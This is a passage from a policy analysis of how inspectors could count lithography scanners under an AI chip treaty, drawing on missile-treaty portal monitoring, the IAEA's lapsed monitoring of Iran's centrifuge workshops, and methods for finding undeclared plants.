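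Inspectors could X-ray a crate without opening it, but the image would show how the lenses or mirrors are arranged, which is among the machine's most valuable secrets. Strong radiation can also darken some kinds of glass. A toolmaker would have much the same two objections as the Soviet officials at Votkinsk. A visual check of the closed housing would reveal less than an X-ray.

**Matching shipments to recipients.** The plant would already have declared the destination. Inspectors at the exit would send the serial and seal numbers to colleagues responsible for the receiving fab, who would check them when the crates arrive and again after engineers install the machine. New START used missile identifiers similarly, combining notices of movements with inspections at bases. If the crates did not arrive by an agreed date, the host state would have to say where they were.

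Unlike a mobile missile, a scanner stays in the same building for years. If inspectors and plant officials disagree at the exit, the inspectors could therefore photograph and seal the crate, let it travel to the declared fab and finish the check there. That would avoid another eight-day wait. A crate not bound for a declared fab should stay at the plant until the two sides agree.

### Three ways to watch a plant

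**Portal monitoring alone** has the longest record. It would detect an unreported set of optics leaving the plant and keep inspectors away from the assembly halls, but it would delay some shipments and require the plant to open crates under clean conditions. START let each side install its own equipment at the exit, and the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists television cameras for the Soviet side.

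However, inspectors at the exit would miss any tools that stay on site, as might happen if Substrate built its X-ray tools and its fabs in the same place. A portal at the assembly plant would also miss optics that the lens maker sent straight to a secret plant. Baker's suggestion of portals at centralised suppliers would help with that, and inspectors might want to monitor the optics factory's exit before the assembly plant's.

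**Cameras in the final test area** would count machines while they are fully assembled. A complete scanner is hard to hide on a test stand, and it has to stay there while engineers calibrate it. If the tests take six weeks, a camera that takes one picture an hour will record each machine about 1,000 times. The pictures can therefore be coarse, and they can be taken from the ceiling with the machine's panels on. The IAEA has used cameras in Iranian centrifuge workshops, but nobody has used them under a treaty to count scanners.

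A camera watching the test stands would record a scanner that the company meant to keep on site, but it would miss a machine if engineers tested its modules separately or tested it in another hall. The company would have to keep the stands in view, which could make the layout harder to change, and would worry about who could see the pictures. Inspectors would still need to visit to service the cameras and check that nobody had blocked or replaced them.

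**Resident inspectors inside the plant** would see the most. They could read the serial numbers on unfinished frames, follow modules between halls and ask why one had disappeared. They might notice preparations for a secret shipment weeks before it reached the exit. But they would learn how the plant solves its production problems, which could be worth more to a competitor than seeing the finished machine. They would also bring more dust into the cleanroom, and the plant would have to stop or cover some work whenever they came through. There is no missile precedent for this design, because the INF Treaty kept its resident inspectors outside and START's procedures also concern what leaves the plant.

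| Way of hiding a scanner | Portal only | Cameras in the test area | Inspectors inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship it without reporting it | Would probably find the optics | Would count it if engineers test it there | Would probably notice |
| Report its optics as a spare | Would notice if no old set returned | Would miss it | Might notice |
| Assemble it for the first time at a fab | Would count the optics | Would miss it | Would probably see the modules |
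| Keep it in a fab on the same site | Would miss it | Would count it if engineers test it there | Would probably notice |
| Send the optics straight to a secret plant | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would miss it |

For a plant like Aishengna's, a portal with a few cameras over the test stands seems best. The number of machines seen by the cameras should match the number leaving through the portal, after allowing for those still in the building, and anyone hiding a scanner would have to get it past both. The added assurance from permanent access to the assembly halls would not justify the loss of secrets, but occasional visits would help to explain a mismatch.

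### Tools that fit in ordinary freight

The portal method works less well as tools get smaller. START's checks were quick because most vehicles leaving the plant could not hold a missile. The parts of an electron-beam writer could travel in ordinary crates and pass for parts of an electron microscope. Inspectors would have to open a large share of the plant's freight, and even then might not be able to tell what a vacuum chamber was for.

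Inspectors don't need to count every slow writer. If each takes a day per wafer, it takes 240 of them to process ten wafers an hour, the rate suggested earlier as the threshold for routine inspections. Inspectors can check a sample of a fleet that size. If 24 of the 240 were missing, asking to see 21 machines, chosen at random by serial number, would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing writer. Periodic visits would be enough, unless someone builds a much faster model.

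Imprint tools are harder to monitor because they have no projection optics to count and their modules may fit in an ordinary lorry. They are faster than electron-beam writers, so a few could matter. Inspectors would probably count them better with cameras where engineers align and test the finished tools than with a portal. Inspectors could also track the templates. These wear out, so a secret fab would need a steady supply, and unexplained orders could be a sign of an imprint tool that the cameras had missed. This is an inference from how the tools work, and tracking templates would fail if the state also made them in secret.

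## What happened when inspectors watched Iran's centrifuge workshops?

For five years, inspectors could keep count of the centrifuges Iran made. In February 2021 Iran shut them out of the workshops, and the IAEA has since concluded that it can never fill the resulting gap in its records.

The monitoring of Iran's centrifuge workshops is probably the closest precedent for monitoring scanner plants. A centrifuge, like a scanner, is an industrial machine that worries other governments because of what it produces. Centrifuge workshops contain no uranium, just as scanner plants make no AI chips. Ordinary nuclear safeguards track uranium, so inspectors needed extra rights to watch the workshops. They got those rights from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States), formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

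### What Iran accepted

The rules are in EEAS's *Annex I*, the European Union diplomatic service's published copy of Iran's nuclear commitments. They focus on two centrifuge parts, the rotor tubes and the bellows (flexible joints between the tubes). Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its tubes and bellows and report every change. Inspectors could count and number them all, including those already inside centrifuges.

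Iran also had to declare the equipment that makes these parts. This equipment includes flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind tubes from carbon fibre; and mandrels, the cores that shape the tubes. The IAEA could monitor the equipment continuously with cameras and seals, so inspectors could compare its use with the number of parts, and the number of parts with the number of finished centrifuges.

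| What Iran accepted | Until | Closest equivalent for scanners |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | January 2026 | A limit on scanners in use |
| Continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges | January 2031 | Seals on stored scanners and spare optics |
| Inventory and monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows | January 2036 | Numbered sets of projection optics |
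| Continuous monitoring of the equipment that makes them | January 2036 | Cameras on machines that polish and measure lenses |

Inspectors were due to monitor centrifuge parts for ten years longer than the limit on working centrifuges lasted. This was sensible because a state with a hidden stock could install it as soon as the limit expired. A lithography treaty should also require production records after any limit on scanners or chips ends.

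The deal also restricted production. Iran could make more of its basic model, the IR-1, only when its stock of spares fell to 500, and then only about as fast as the working machines broke down. After eight years it could make two advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, at up to 200 of each a year, but without rotors until the end of the tenth year. A centrifuge can't enrich anything without a rotor, so the workshops could keep operating without adding to Iran's capacity. Negotiators could apply the same idea to a temporary freeze on scanners by letting a plant build frames and stages but not fit the projection optics.

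Two other rules resemble measures suggested earlier for scanner plants. Iran could replace broken centrifuges only one for one, and the IAEA had to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it. This is similar to counting each spare set of optics as a new scanner until an old set is returned. Iran also had to do all its mechanical testing of centrifuges at two named sites. A similar rule for scanners would help inspectors whose cameras cover only the test stands.

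The monitoring was cheap. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimated that checking all of Iran's commitments under the deal and the Additional Protocol would cost €10.4 million a year. That is about half the $25 million, in today's money, that the American estimates of 1988 imply for 30 inspectors at one missile plant.

### How the inspectors lost count

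Monitoring began on 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments in stages. On 23 February 2021 it dropped the rest, including the Additional Protocol. The IAEA has not verified Iran's centrifuge manufacturing since then.

At first, under a temporary arrangement, Iran let the cameras continue to record but kept the recordings, which it would hand over later. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) explain in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors had to replace the memory cards and batteries at least every three months. When Iran did not let them in by 24 August 2021, the IAEA could no longer be confident that the equipment was still recording.

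An explosion at Natanz in April had already shown why the recordings mattered. By late August, Iran had replaced most of the centrifuges it lost. The number it took out of storage would have been good evidence of how many the explosion had destroyed, but Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA could not see the data from the storage area.

In June 2021 someone attacked a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. Iran removed all four of the IAEA's cameras and later showed them to inspectors. Two were intact, one was badly damaged and one was destroyed. The inspectors recovered data from three and put it under seal without looking at it. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

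Iran agreed on 12 September to let inspectors service their equipment. According to the International Crisis Group, they did so later that month everywhere except at Karaj, which Iran's representative said was still under security and judicial investigation. In November the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda reported that Iranian authorities were examining whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, categorically rejected the idea. A senior diplomat said at the time that the agency could not tell whether the Karaj workshop was operating.

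Iran agreed in December to let the cameras return to Karaj, but on 19 January 2022 it told the IAEA that it would make the parts at Esfahan instead. Inspectors installed cameras at the new workshop five days later, before production started there, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International. They also put seals on the machines at Karaj. This was good practice for a move, but nobody outside Iran had been able to watch the old workshop for seven months. Diplomats did not know whether equipment had left Karaj in that time, and cameras at Esfahan could not show whether a third workshop existed.

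In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the deal had added. Inspectors call an unbroken record of items "continuity of knowledge". The IAEA reported in September 2025 that it had lost this for the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, "which it will not be possible to restore". Even if Iran handed over every surviving recording, inspectors would still not have the missing footage from Karaj or any footage from after June 2022.

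### The lorries at Fordow

In 2024, inspectors watched lorries bring IR-6 centrifuges into Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain south of Tehran, according to Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025). Iran had told the IAEA that it would install hundreds more of these machines, so the inspectors expected them, but they did not know where the machines had come from.

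This account comes from one unnamed official familiar with the monitoring. The IAEA's reports support the wider point, since the agency acknowledges in them that it did not know where Iran made and stored its centrifuges or how many it had. Inspectors could see about 20,000 installed at the enrichment plants but did not know how many more Iran had made in recent years and put somewhere else.

The inspectors still had very good access to the enrichment plants. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the IAEA carried out almost daily inspections in Iran until June 2025. Better inspections at Fordow would not have helped, because inspectors who saw 300 centrifuges arrive there could not have told whether the workshop had made 300 or 3,000. Inspectors at a Chinese fab would have the same problem if they saw three new scanners arrive but had no count from the assembly plant.

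### Strikes on the workshops

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025) reported on 21 June that a centrifuge workshop at Esfahan was the third such site hit in Israel's attacks. The IAEA had once monitored the workshop with cameras. The earlier targets were the workshop at Karaj and a research centre in Tehran that made and tested advanced rotors.

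No public evidence shows that Iran's declarations or the IAEA's data guided these strikes. The published text of the deal names the Tehran centre, and the 2021 attack had made Karaj well known, but Israel also had its own intelligence on the programme. The record shows only that past monitoring did not protect the workshops.

The bombing also left it unclear how many centrifuges Iran has. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* judges that the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that had been operating. Nearly 4,000 others were not running, which made them less vulnerable to blast, and Iran may be able to salvage some of them. According to the assessment, Iran may also have undeclared centrifuges elsewhere.

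The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. Some inspections resumed that autumn. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged nuclear facility except a power plant in early construction. They had visited none of the bombed ones. The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

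The IAEA's governing board had asked for reports on Iran's centrifuge inventories. In June 2026 the IAEA replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not provide any information on the current inventory or say whether Iran was still making centrifuges. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the bombing.

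Grossi was more hopeful that summer. DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026) quotes him as confident that inspections would happen under an interim deal between Iran and the United States. They had not happened by 13 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says the IAEA reported that day that it had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant since the summer. The board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Iran has ruled out regular monitoring for now, citing the threat of further attack.

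The same report expressed growing concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. An unlocated plant is more worrying when nobody knows how many centrifuges are available to fill it. A secret fab and an unknown number of scanners would present the same problem.

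Foreign governments now have to look for the information in other ways. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the US State Department has offered a $20 million reward for details of Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel. The reward is nearly twice the IAEA's estimated annual budget for monitoring the deal.

### Would the same happen with scanners?

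A gap in production records can remain after monitoring resumes, because new cameras record only the machines made from then on. Returning inspectors can count only what the host state shows them, so they can't count what it made and moved while they were away. Specialists quoted by Reuters expected any new agreement with Iran to start with a fresh baseline, as complete a picture as possible of the whole programme. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought establishing this baseline might take months. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said the baseline would depend partly on Iran's cooperation and might still be incomplete.

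For scanners, inspectors could at least put a limit on their ignorance:

most machines unaccounted for = yearly capacity × years without monitoring − machines found

Suppose a plant can finish 20 scanners a year and the host state cuts off monitoring for 16 months, about as long as Iran withheld the data before it removed the cameras. The plant could finish 26 scanners in that time. If it then shows inspectors 15 new ones, as many as 11 could be missing, though the true number might be zero. Inspectors need to know the plant's capacity to calculate that upper limit, which is a good reason to include capacity in the production declaration, even though it matters less while monitoring is working.

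Outside records could narrow the range. If the plant needs one imported part per scanner, had none in stock and received only 18 during the gap, no more than three scanners can be missing. Few such checks were possible in Iran by the time it cut access. Voûte and Lincy (2021) conclude in *Beyond the IR-1* that parts and materials Iran once had to import had probably stopped being bottlenecks. China's scanner makers reportedly still need some Japanese parts, so a gap in monitoring would be easier to repair now than after they have replaced those parts.

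Scanners that stayed missing would be a problem for longer than missing centrifuges. Centrifuges fail often enough that the deal tied Iran's production of IR-1s to their failure rate, but a scanner hidden during a short dispute over access could still be printing chips decades later.

The Fordow episode supports counting lithography tools at the assembly plant as well as the fab, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. No public evidence shows that Iran has run a secret enrichment plant with centrifuges made since 2021. The harm so far is that nobody can rule it out, and any future agreement has to start from that uncertainty. An AI treaty could suffer the same harm even if the host state hid nothing.

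A treaty can't stop a host state from ending access, but it can limit what inspectors lose when that happens. The worst feature of the 2021 arrangement was that Iran kept the recordings. The earlier nuclear deal had provided for some measurements to be transferred automatically, but only to IAEA offices at the nuclear sites in Iran. If cameras at a scanner plant sent their pictures abroad every day, the inspectorate would still have every picture sent before access ended. A second recorder in another building would protect against a loss like the one at Karaj. Toolmakers would object to sending pictures abroad, although low-resolution pictures would be enough to count machines.

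The treaty could also forbid the plant from shipping scanners while monitoring is down. A state determined to leave the treaty would ignore this rule, but one that claimed to have a technical problem, or wanted to investigate an attack, would have a reason to restore the cameras quickly. If lorries kept leaving the plant, satellites might see them, and other governments would not have to wait months to decide whether the interruption was innocent.

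States other than the host can also break the arrangement. Iran argued that it was entitled to withdraw the extra access because the United States had left the deal first, and in 2025 the bombing forced the inspectors out. Negotiators should therefore agree in advance whether production monitoring continues if another party stops meeting its obligations.

### Where the comparison fails

Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, while Aishengna plans to make about 20 scanners in 2027. Inspectors could know each scanner individually, which would have been much harder with centrifuges. But they would have less room for error. The deal let Iran keep hundreds of spare centrifuges because it takes many working together to enrich a useful amount of uranium, whereas one spare scanner could equip a secret fab.

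Scanners are also much larger than centrifuges. Voûte and Lincy estimate that an IR-6 centrifuge is 160 to 168 centimetres tall, with a casing 30 centimetres wide. At that size, about 320 unpacked centrifuges could stand upright in a lorry trailer 12 metres long and 2.4 metres wide. A single EUV scanner needs 20 lorries or more, and even a smaller immersion machine travels in many crates. A scanner plant would also be harder to move than a rotor-tube workshop, because it needs cleanrooms and test stands. Iran probably found it easier to hide production from inspectors than a scanner maker would.

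The IAEA tracks uranium as well as centrifuges, and a hidden centrifuge is useless without uranium. In Iran, however, the agency has lost its record of uranium ore concentrate too. A hidden lithography scanner needs silicon wafers and photoresist, but suppliers sell these in large quantities to ordinary fabs. Inspectors who lost count of scanners would therefore have to rely on finding the fab or the chips.

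The biggest difference between the Iran deal and an AI treaty is political. The 2015 deal limited one state, which accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief. Once the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran had less to lose by shutting the inspectors out. In a treaty between China and the United States, each side could have inspectors in the other's plants, so a government that expelled them would expect to lose its own access. That would give both governments a reason Iran never had to keep the cameras running. But if the arrangement broke down, outside pressure would be weaker, because both countries can veto Security Council action.

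## How would an undeclared plant be found?

Other states would most likely discover an undeclared plant through someone who knew about it, or through purchases and staff movements that did not fit the declared industry. Satellites would help less, because a scanner plant looks much like any other cleanroom factory from above.

The strongest technical objection to monitoring declared plants is that a state could build a secret one. If it assembles scanners somewhere else, the cameras and portals at its declared plant will give an accurate count of the machines made there but miss the ones that matter most. Nuclear history supports this objection. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Inspections may have deterred such attempts. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities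 while those safeguards were in force, and the safeguards did not reveal them.

A treaty would therefore have to include a search for secret plants. Monitoring the declared plants would still make cheating harder, since a state could no longer divert a few machines from an existing production line. It would have to set up a second plant with its own building, staff and suppliers.

### Signs of an assembly plant

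Clean rooms need large fans, filters and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph any of it that is on the roof or beside the building. However, factories that make displays, drugs or ordinary electronics have similar equipment. Vibration control is harder to see from above, because the heavy foundations that separate sensitive machines from the rest of the floor are visible only during construction.

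Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors looking for secret plants can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and a scanner plant would leave no such trace on its surroundings.

Specialist staff are a better clue. Few people know how to align a projection lens or tune a wafer stage, and many can be identified from public records of their patents, papers and former employers. A new plant has to recruit some of them, through job notices or private approaches, and people who turn down an offer may talk about it.

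The plant also needs lenses, lasers, stages and measuring instruments from a few precision suppliers. Foreign governments can check orders placed with their own companies, but the host state controls the records of its own suppliers. The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A lithography treaty could set up a similar channel for scanner parts, so any purchase outside it would be suspicious in itself.

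To test a scanner, engineers need wafers, photoresist, masks and equipment to develop and measure the printed patterns. The quantities are tiny compared with a fab's orders, but a company with no declared fab or tool plant would have little reason to buy the whole set. Finally, the plant has to deliver its finished machines, though if they went to a secret fab, no inspectors would be there to see them arrive.

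Nobody has tested such a search on a lithography plant, so the ratings below are rough judgements. Small imprint and electron-beam workshops would leave fewer signs.

| What the plant needs | Satellites | Purchase records | Job notices and company registers | Informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rooms | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Vibration control | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Specialist staff | None | None | Good | Good |
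| Precision suppliers | None | Good if foreign, poor if domestic | Fair | Good |
| Test wafers and masks | None | Poor | None | Fair |
| Deliveries to fabs | Fair | Poor | None | Good |

Informants are an effective way to find a plant in every row of the table because so many people have to know something about it. Suppose 350 people know about a plant, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign government in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰, or about 30 percent.

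The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to encourage people to report violations. It would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who do so, and cancel any confidentiality contract that would prevent them from reporting. Parties would also offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues consider paying them as well, but warn that some governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own country.

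### What reporters learned about Aishengna

The reporting on Aishengna, which had no website, gives some idea of how well these sources work. In the Reuters story that The Straits Times carried, an unnamed person supplied the company's name, and corporate and recruitment records linked it to Yuliangsheng through a shared address.

The documents supported the story, but reporters might never have found the company through them alone. The name Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group doesn't suggest lithography, so a reporter without a tip would have had little reason to pick it out of the register. The report came almost three years after the company was founded, and production had reportedly begun by then. Intelligence services may have known about the company sooner.

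Aishengna was also an easy case, because it had registered under its own name and left recruitment records. The EUV laboratory in Shenzhen was harder because its staff used false identities, yet Reuters described it within a year of the prototype's reported completion. People again provided the main evidence. These two cases are encouraging, but they don't show how often such projects stay hidden, because nobody can count the ones reporters missed. Reuters also did not identify Aishengna's assembly building, which inspectors would have to find before visiting.

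An inspectorate could do this kind of research continuously. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new material twice a day. It collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results.

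Krawec proposes a public version for AI that would include patent filings and shipping data on computing hardware. A lithography version could add job notices, public tenders and company registrations. It would not need the host state's permission, so it is one of the easiest measures to start before a treaty exists. But the host state could restrict access to its registers or keep a sensitive company out of them.

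### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. None of the investigations in the four states began mainly through the IAEA's routine work.

| State | What led to the investigation | What it implies for a scanner search |
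|---|---|---|
| Syria | Western agencies reported a reactor after Israel had bombed it | A government may act on intelligence before sharing it |
| North Korea | The United States gave the IAEA tips about undeclared sites | Inspectors may depend on a rival of the host state |
| Iran | Agencies gave tips about the first two sites; Iran reported a third, reportedly after learning that the West had found it | A state may confess once it expects exposure |
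| Iraq | Defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors exceptional powers | Ordinary inspections can miss a large programme |

The Iranian case is less clear than the table suggests. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with revealing the first two sites, but Baker is more convinced by the argument that American intelligence told the IAEA first.

This record is thin, and almost all of it comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol was meant to make secret sites easier to find, but Baker calls it nearly untested for that purpose, because no state is known to have built a secret fuel-cycle facility while the protocol was in force there. Even with the protocol, the IAEA often cannot rule out secret activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both the protocol and standard safeguards. An AI inspectorate should expect to reach the same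 inconclusive result for many countries.

Some secret nuclear programs may also be missing from the record because they were never discovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, partly because a government that builds nuclear weapons usually wants others to know, for deterrence and prestige. A government with a hidden scanner plant would have no such reason to reveal it, so a lack of known cases would be weaker evidence that none exist.

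Even a successful search can take years. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Baker still considers the monitoring adequate because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A plant making 20 scanners a year could build 100 in five years, and even one scanner would matter. Monitors would have to find the plant while it was still under construction or testing its first machines.

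### How declared plants help the search

Inspectors learn from declared plants what normal production looks like, including how many people and parts it takes. According to Krawec, the IAEA similarly compares states' reports with its inspectors' findings and with outside information. The first inspections under North Korea's safeguards agreement found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

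Laser sales could provide a similar check, since every DUV scanner needs a laser. Suppose several years of declarations show that a country's fabs need eight replacement lasers a year, give or take two. If the declared plants finish 20 scanners in a year, the plants and fabs together should need about 28 lasers. If the laser makers sell 34, four would be unexplained even if the fabs needed ten replacements. One extra laser would fall within the normal variation, so this method is better at detecting a production line than a single machine.

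Inspectors could also track specialist staff. If ten of the 40 engineers who align lenses at a declared plant resigned in one year and none turned up at another known employer, inspectors would have good reason to ask where they had gone. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing AI researchers and monitoring where they work. They say states could extend this to chip engineers at extra cost, or save money by monitoring companies instead. Scanner assembly involves far fewer people than chipmaking as a whole, so tracking its key specialists might be affordable.

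An innocent company could explain the extra lasers or the resignations, and a false explanation would give inspectors another claim to check. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the barite as being for acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed the suspected reactor.

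The duty to declare also makes a discovery easier to interpret. An undeclared scanner plant would violate the treaty whatever its machines were for, so the state could not defend it by saying that it was an ordinary business nobody had asked about.

A serious weakness of this baseline is that it would miss engineers and equipment that a state moved to a secret plant before the treaty began, because they would never have appeared in the declared figures. Inspectors should therefore ask for employment and supplier records from several years before the first declaration.

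### Adding up the chances

Several weak chances of discovery can add up to a strong one. Suppose that in a given year satellites have a 10 percent chance of revealing a secret plant, purchase records 30 percent, job notices and company registers 20 percent, and informants 30 percent. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If the four chances are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

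0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.35

That leaves a 65 percent chance of discovery in the first year. The chance of discovery within three years is 96 percent, above the 90 percent that the IAEA aims for when it checks declared stocks of the most sensitive nuclear material.

However, the four chances are unlikely to be independent, because a state that takes secrecy seriously will weaken all of them at once. Suppose half of all secret plants are well hidden, and each method has only a fifth of its average chance of finding them. Satellites then have a 2 percent chance, purchase records 6 percent, and the other two methods 4 and 6 percent. For the badly hidden half, the chances are 18, 54, 36 and 54 percent, in the same order. Each method's average chance is unchanged, but the chance that at least one of them finds a plant is lower.

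| Years of searching | Independent chances | Linked chances, all plants | Linked chances, well-hidden plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 53% | 17% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 31% |
| 3 | 96% | 71% | 43% |

The search finds nearly all the badly hidden plants in the first two years. Those that remain are mostly well hidden, and it would take more than 12 years to reach a 90 percent chance of finding a well-hidden plant. A government that multiplied the separate chances together would therefore be far too confident.

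Adding a source of evidence that the host state doesn't control would help more than adding one that the host could defeat with the same secrecy it uses against the others. If a foreign supplier's records had a 25 percent chance each year of exposing even a well-hidden plant, the chance of finding one within three years would rise from 43 to 76 percent. Chinese scanners contain Japanese parts, so Japanese suppliers' records may be such a source for now.

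### Who can order an inspection?

A tip or a missing laser can only raise a suspicion. To confirm or dismiss it, someone has to enter the building, usually through a challenge inspection. Existing and proposed agreements differ in how easily a government can block such an inspection.

| Agreement | Who can ask | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA | The host state can say it is unable to give access and must then try to satisfy the IAEA another way |
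| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | Three-quarters of its Executive Council, or 31 of 41 members, within 12 hours |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Any party | 22 of 51 Executive Council members, since 30 must approve |
| MIRI's draft | Any party | Any one member of its Executive Council |

The Additional Protocol's rule for undeclared locations suits nuclear material better than scanners. Inspectors start with environmental samples and use other methods only if the samples are inconclusive. If the state cannot let them in, it may offer access to places nearby, where inspectors might find uranium particles but would not find a scanner.

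MIRI's draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it requires every member of the Executive Council to agree before an inspection goes ahead. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes against it. The draft's first members would be China and the United States, the two countries where challenge inspections matter most, so China could veto an inspection in Shanghai and the United States could veto one in California.

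The draft's other rules would work quite well for scanners. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect any vehicle that leaves, so nobody could easily drive the optics away. But a host state with a seat on the Council would learn of the request while members were still discussing it, so the watch should start when a party makes the request. The draft allows inspections only on credible information about "dangerous AI activities", and negotiators should state that these include undeclared lithography plants.

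Scher and colleagues would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and false alarms could use these up quickly. If a country had 2,000 factories with large clean rooms and satellite analysts wrongly suspected one in 50, they would produce 40 false leads, enough for two years of inspections. Baker suggests using cheap methods to narrow the list and keeping expensive ones for the remaining sites, much as health officials test pooled samples before testing individuals. Checking purchase records and staff movements could rule out most of the 40 before anyone requested an inspection.

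A fixed limit on inspections could also make the veto unnecessary. Each side could carry out a few inspections a year that the other had no right to refuse, and the small number would protect both from harassment. The INF Treaty and its successors gave each side a yearly quota of inspections, but only at declared sites.

A right to inspect does little if governments are afraid to use it. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. A yearly quota of inspections might reduce this problem, because both sides would come to expect that some would find nothing.

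A host state could still break the rules and keep the inspectors out. In principle, the IAEA can report a state to the Security Council without proving a violation, as long as it cannot verify compliance. It reported North Korea on this basis in 1993, after the country refused a special inspection. Since the United States and China can both veto Security Council action, an AI treaty would need a different penalty. The treaty could let the other side suspend inspections of its own plants, or stop approving transfers of chipmaking equipment, until the host state opened the building.

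## How intrusive would this be for a state's chip programme?

For China, a scanner count would be very intrusive, mainly because the United States could use the results to tighten its export controls. Inspectors can count scanners without learning much about how they work, but they have to know how many a plant has finished and who received them. China has good reason to keep those facts from a government that is trying to slow its chipmaking.

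### What could a host state lose?

| Possible loss | Declaration fields that expose it | Monitoring steps that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Design secrets | Tool types | Showing inspectors a packed set of optics; X-rays; entry to the assembly halls |
| True output and its bottlenecks | Machines started, finished, scrapped and stored; capacity; planned output | Counting at the exit; recording modules as they arrive; cameras over the test stands |
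| Names of suppliers and customers | Owner; serial numbers of main modules; recipients | Recording modules as they arrive; checks at fabs |
| Locations | Addresses, coordinates, buildings and destinations | Every visit, including challenge inspections |

Design secrets are the easiest to protect. Of the properties a state would declare, wavelength and aperture reveal little about an immersion scanner. Overlay is more sensitive, because it would help a rival judge how soon the Chinese machines could replace ASML's. The treaty could require a state to declare only whether overlay is better or worse than a fixed limit. Inspectors inside the assembly halls could learn far more, such as how workers align a lens and how often they have to start again.

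Production figures can show what is holding a programme back. Suppose a plant that could finish 20 scanners a year starts 12 and finishes five. If inspectors at the gate recorded 12 wafer stages arriving but only five sets of optics, another government can infer that the plant is short of optics. It could then press foreign companies to stop selling lens glass or polishing machines to China. Even the total alone could do harm, because a low figure would suggest that existing controls work, and a high one would give supporters of the controls an argument for tightening them.

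The treaty can't work without the shipment field, which discloses customers' names. Suppliers' names matter less to the count, but a module's serial number can identify its maker, and the optics maker would file its own reports.

A state also can't hide the address of a plant with foreign inspectors at its gate. An enemy could use the address to plan sabotage or a military strike, and Israel has bombed Iranian centrifuge workshops that the IAEA once monitored. A strike on a factory in Shanghai would risk war between nuclear powers, so sabotage is the more realistic fear. Declaring the plants of a company like SMEE, which exhibits at trade fairs, would tell foreign governments little they don't already know. Declaring the EUV laboratory in Shenzhen, where some staff reportedly work under false names, would reveal much more.

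### Export controls in late 2026

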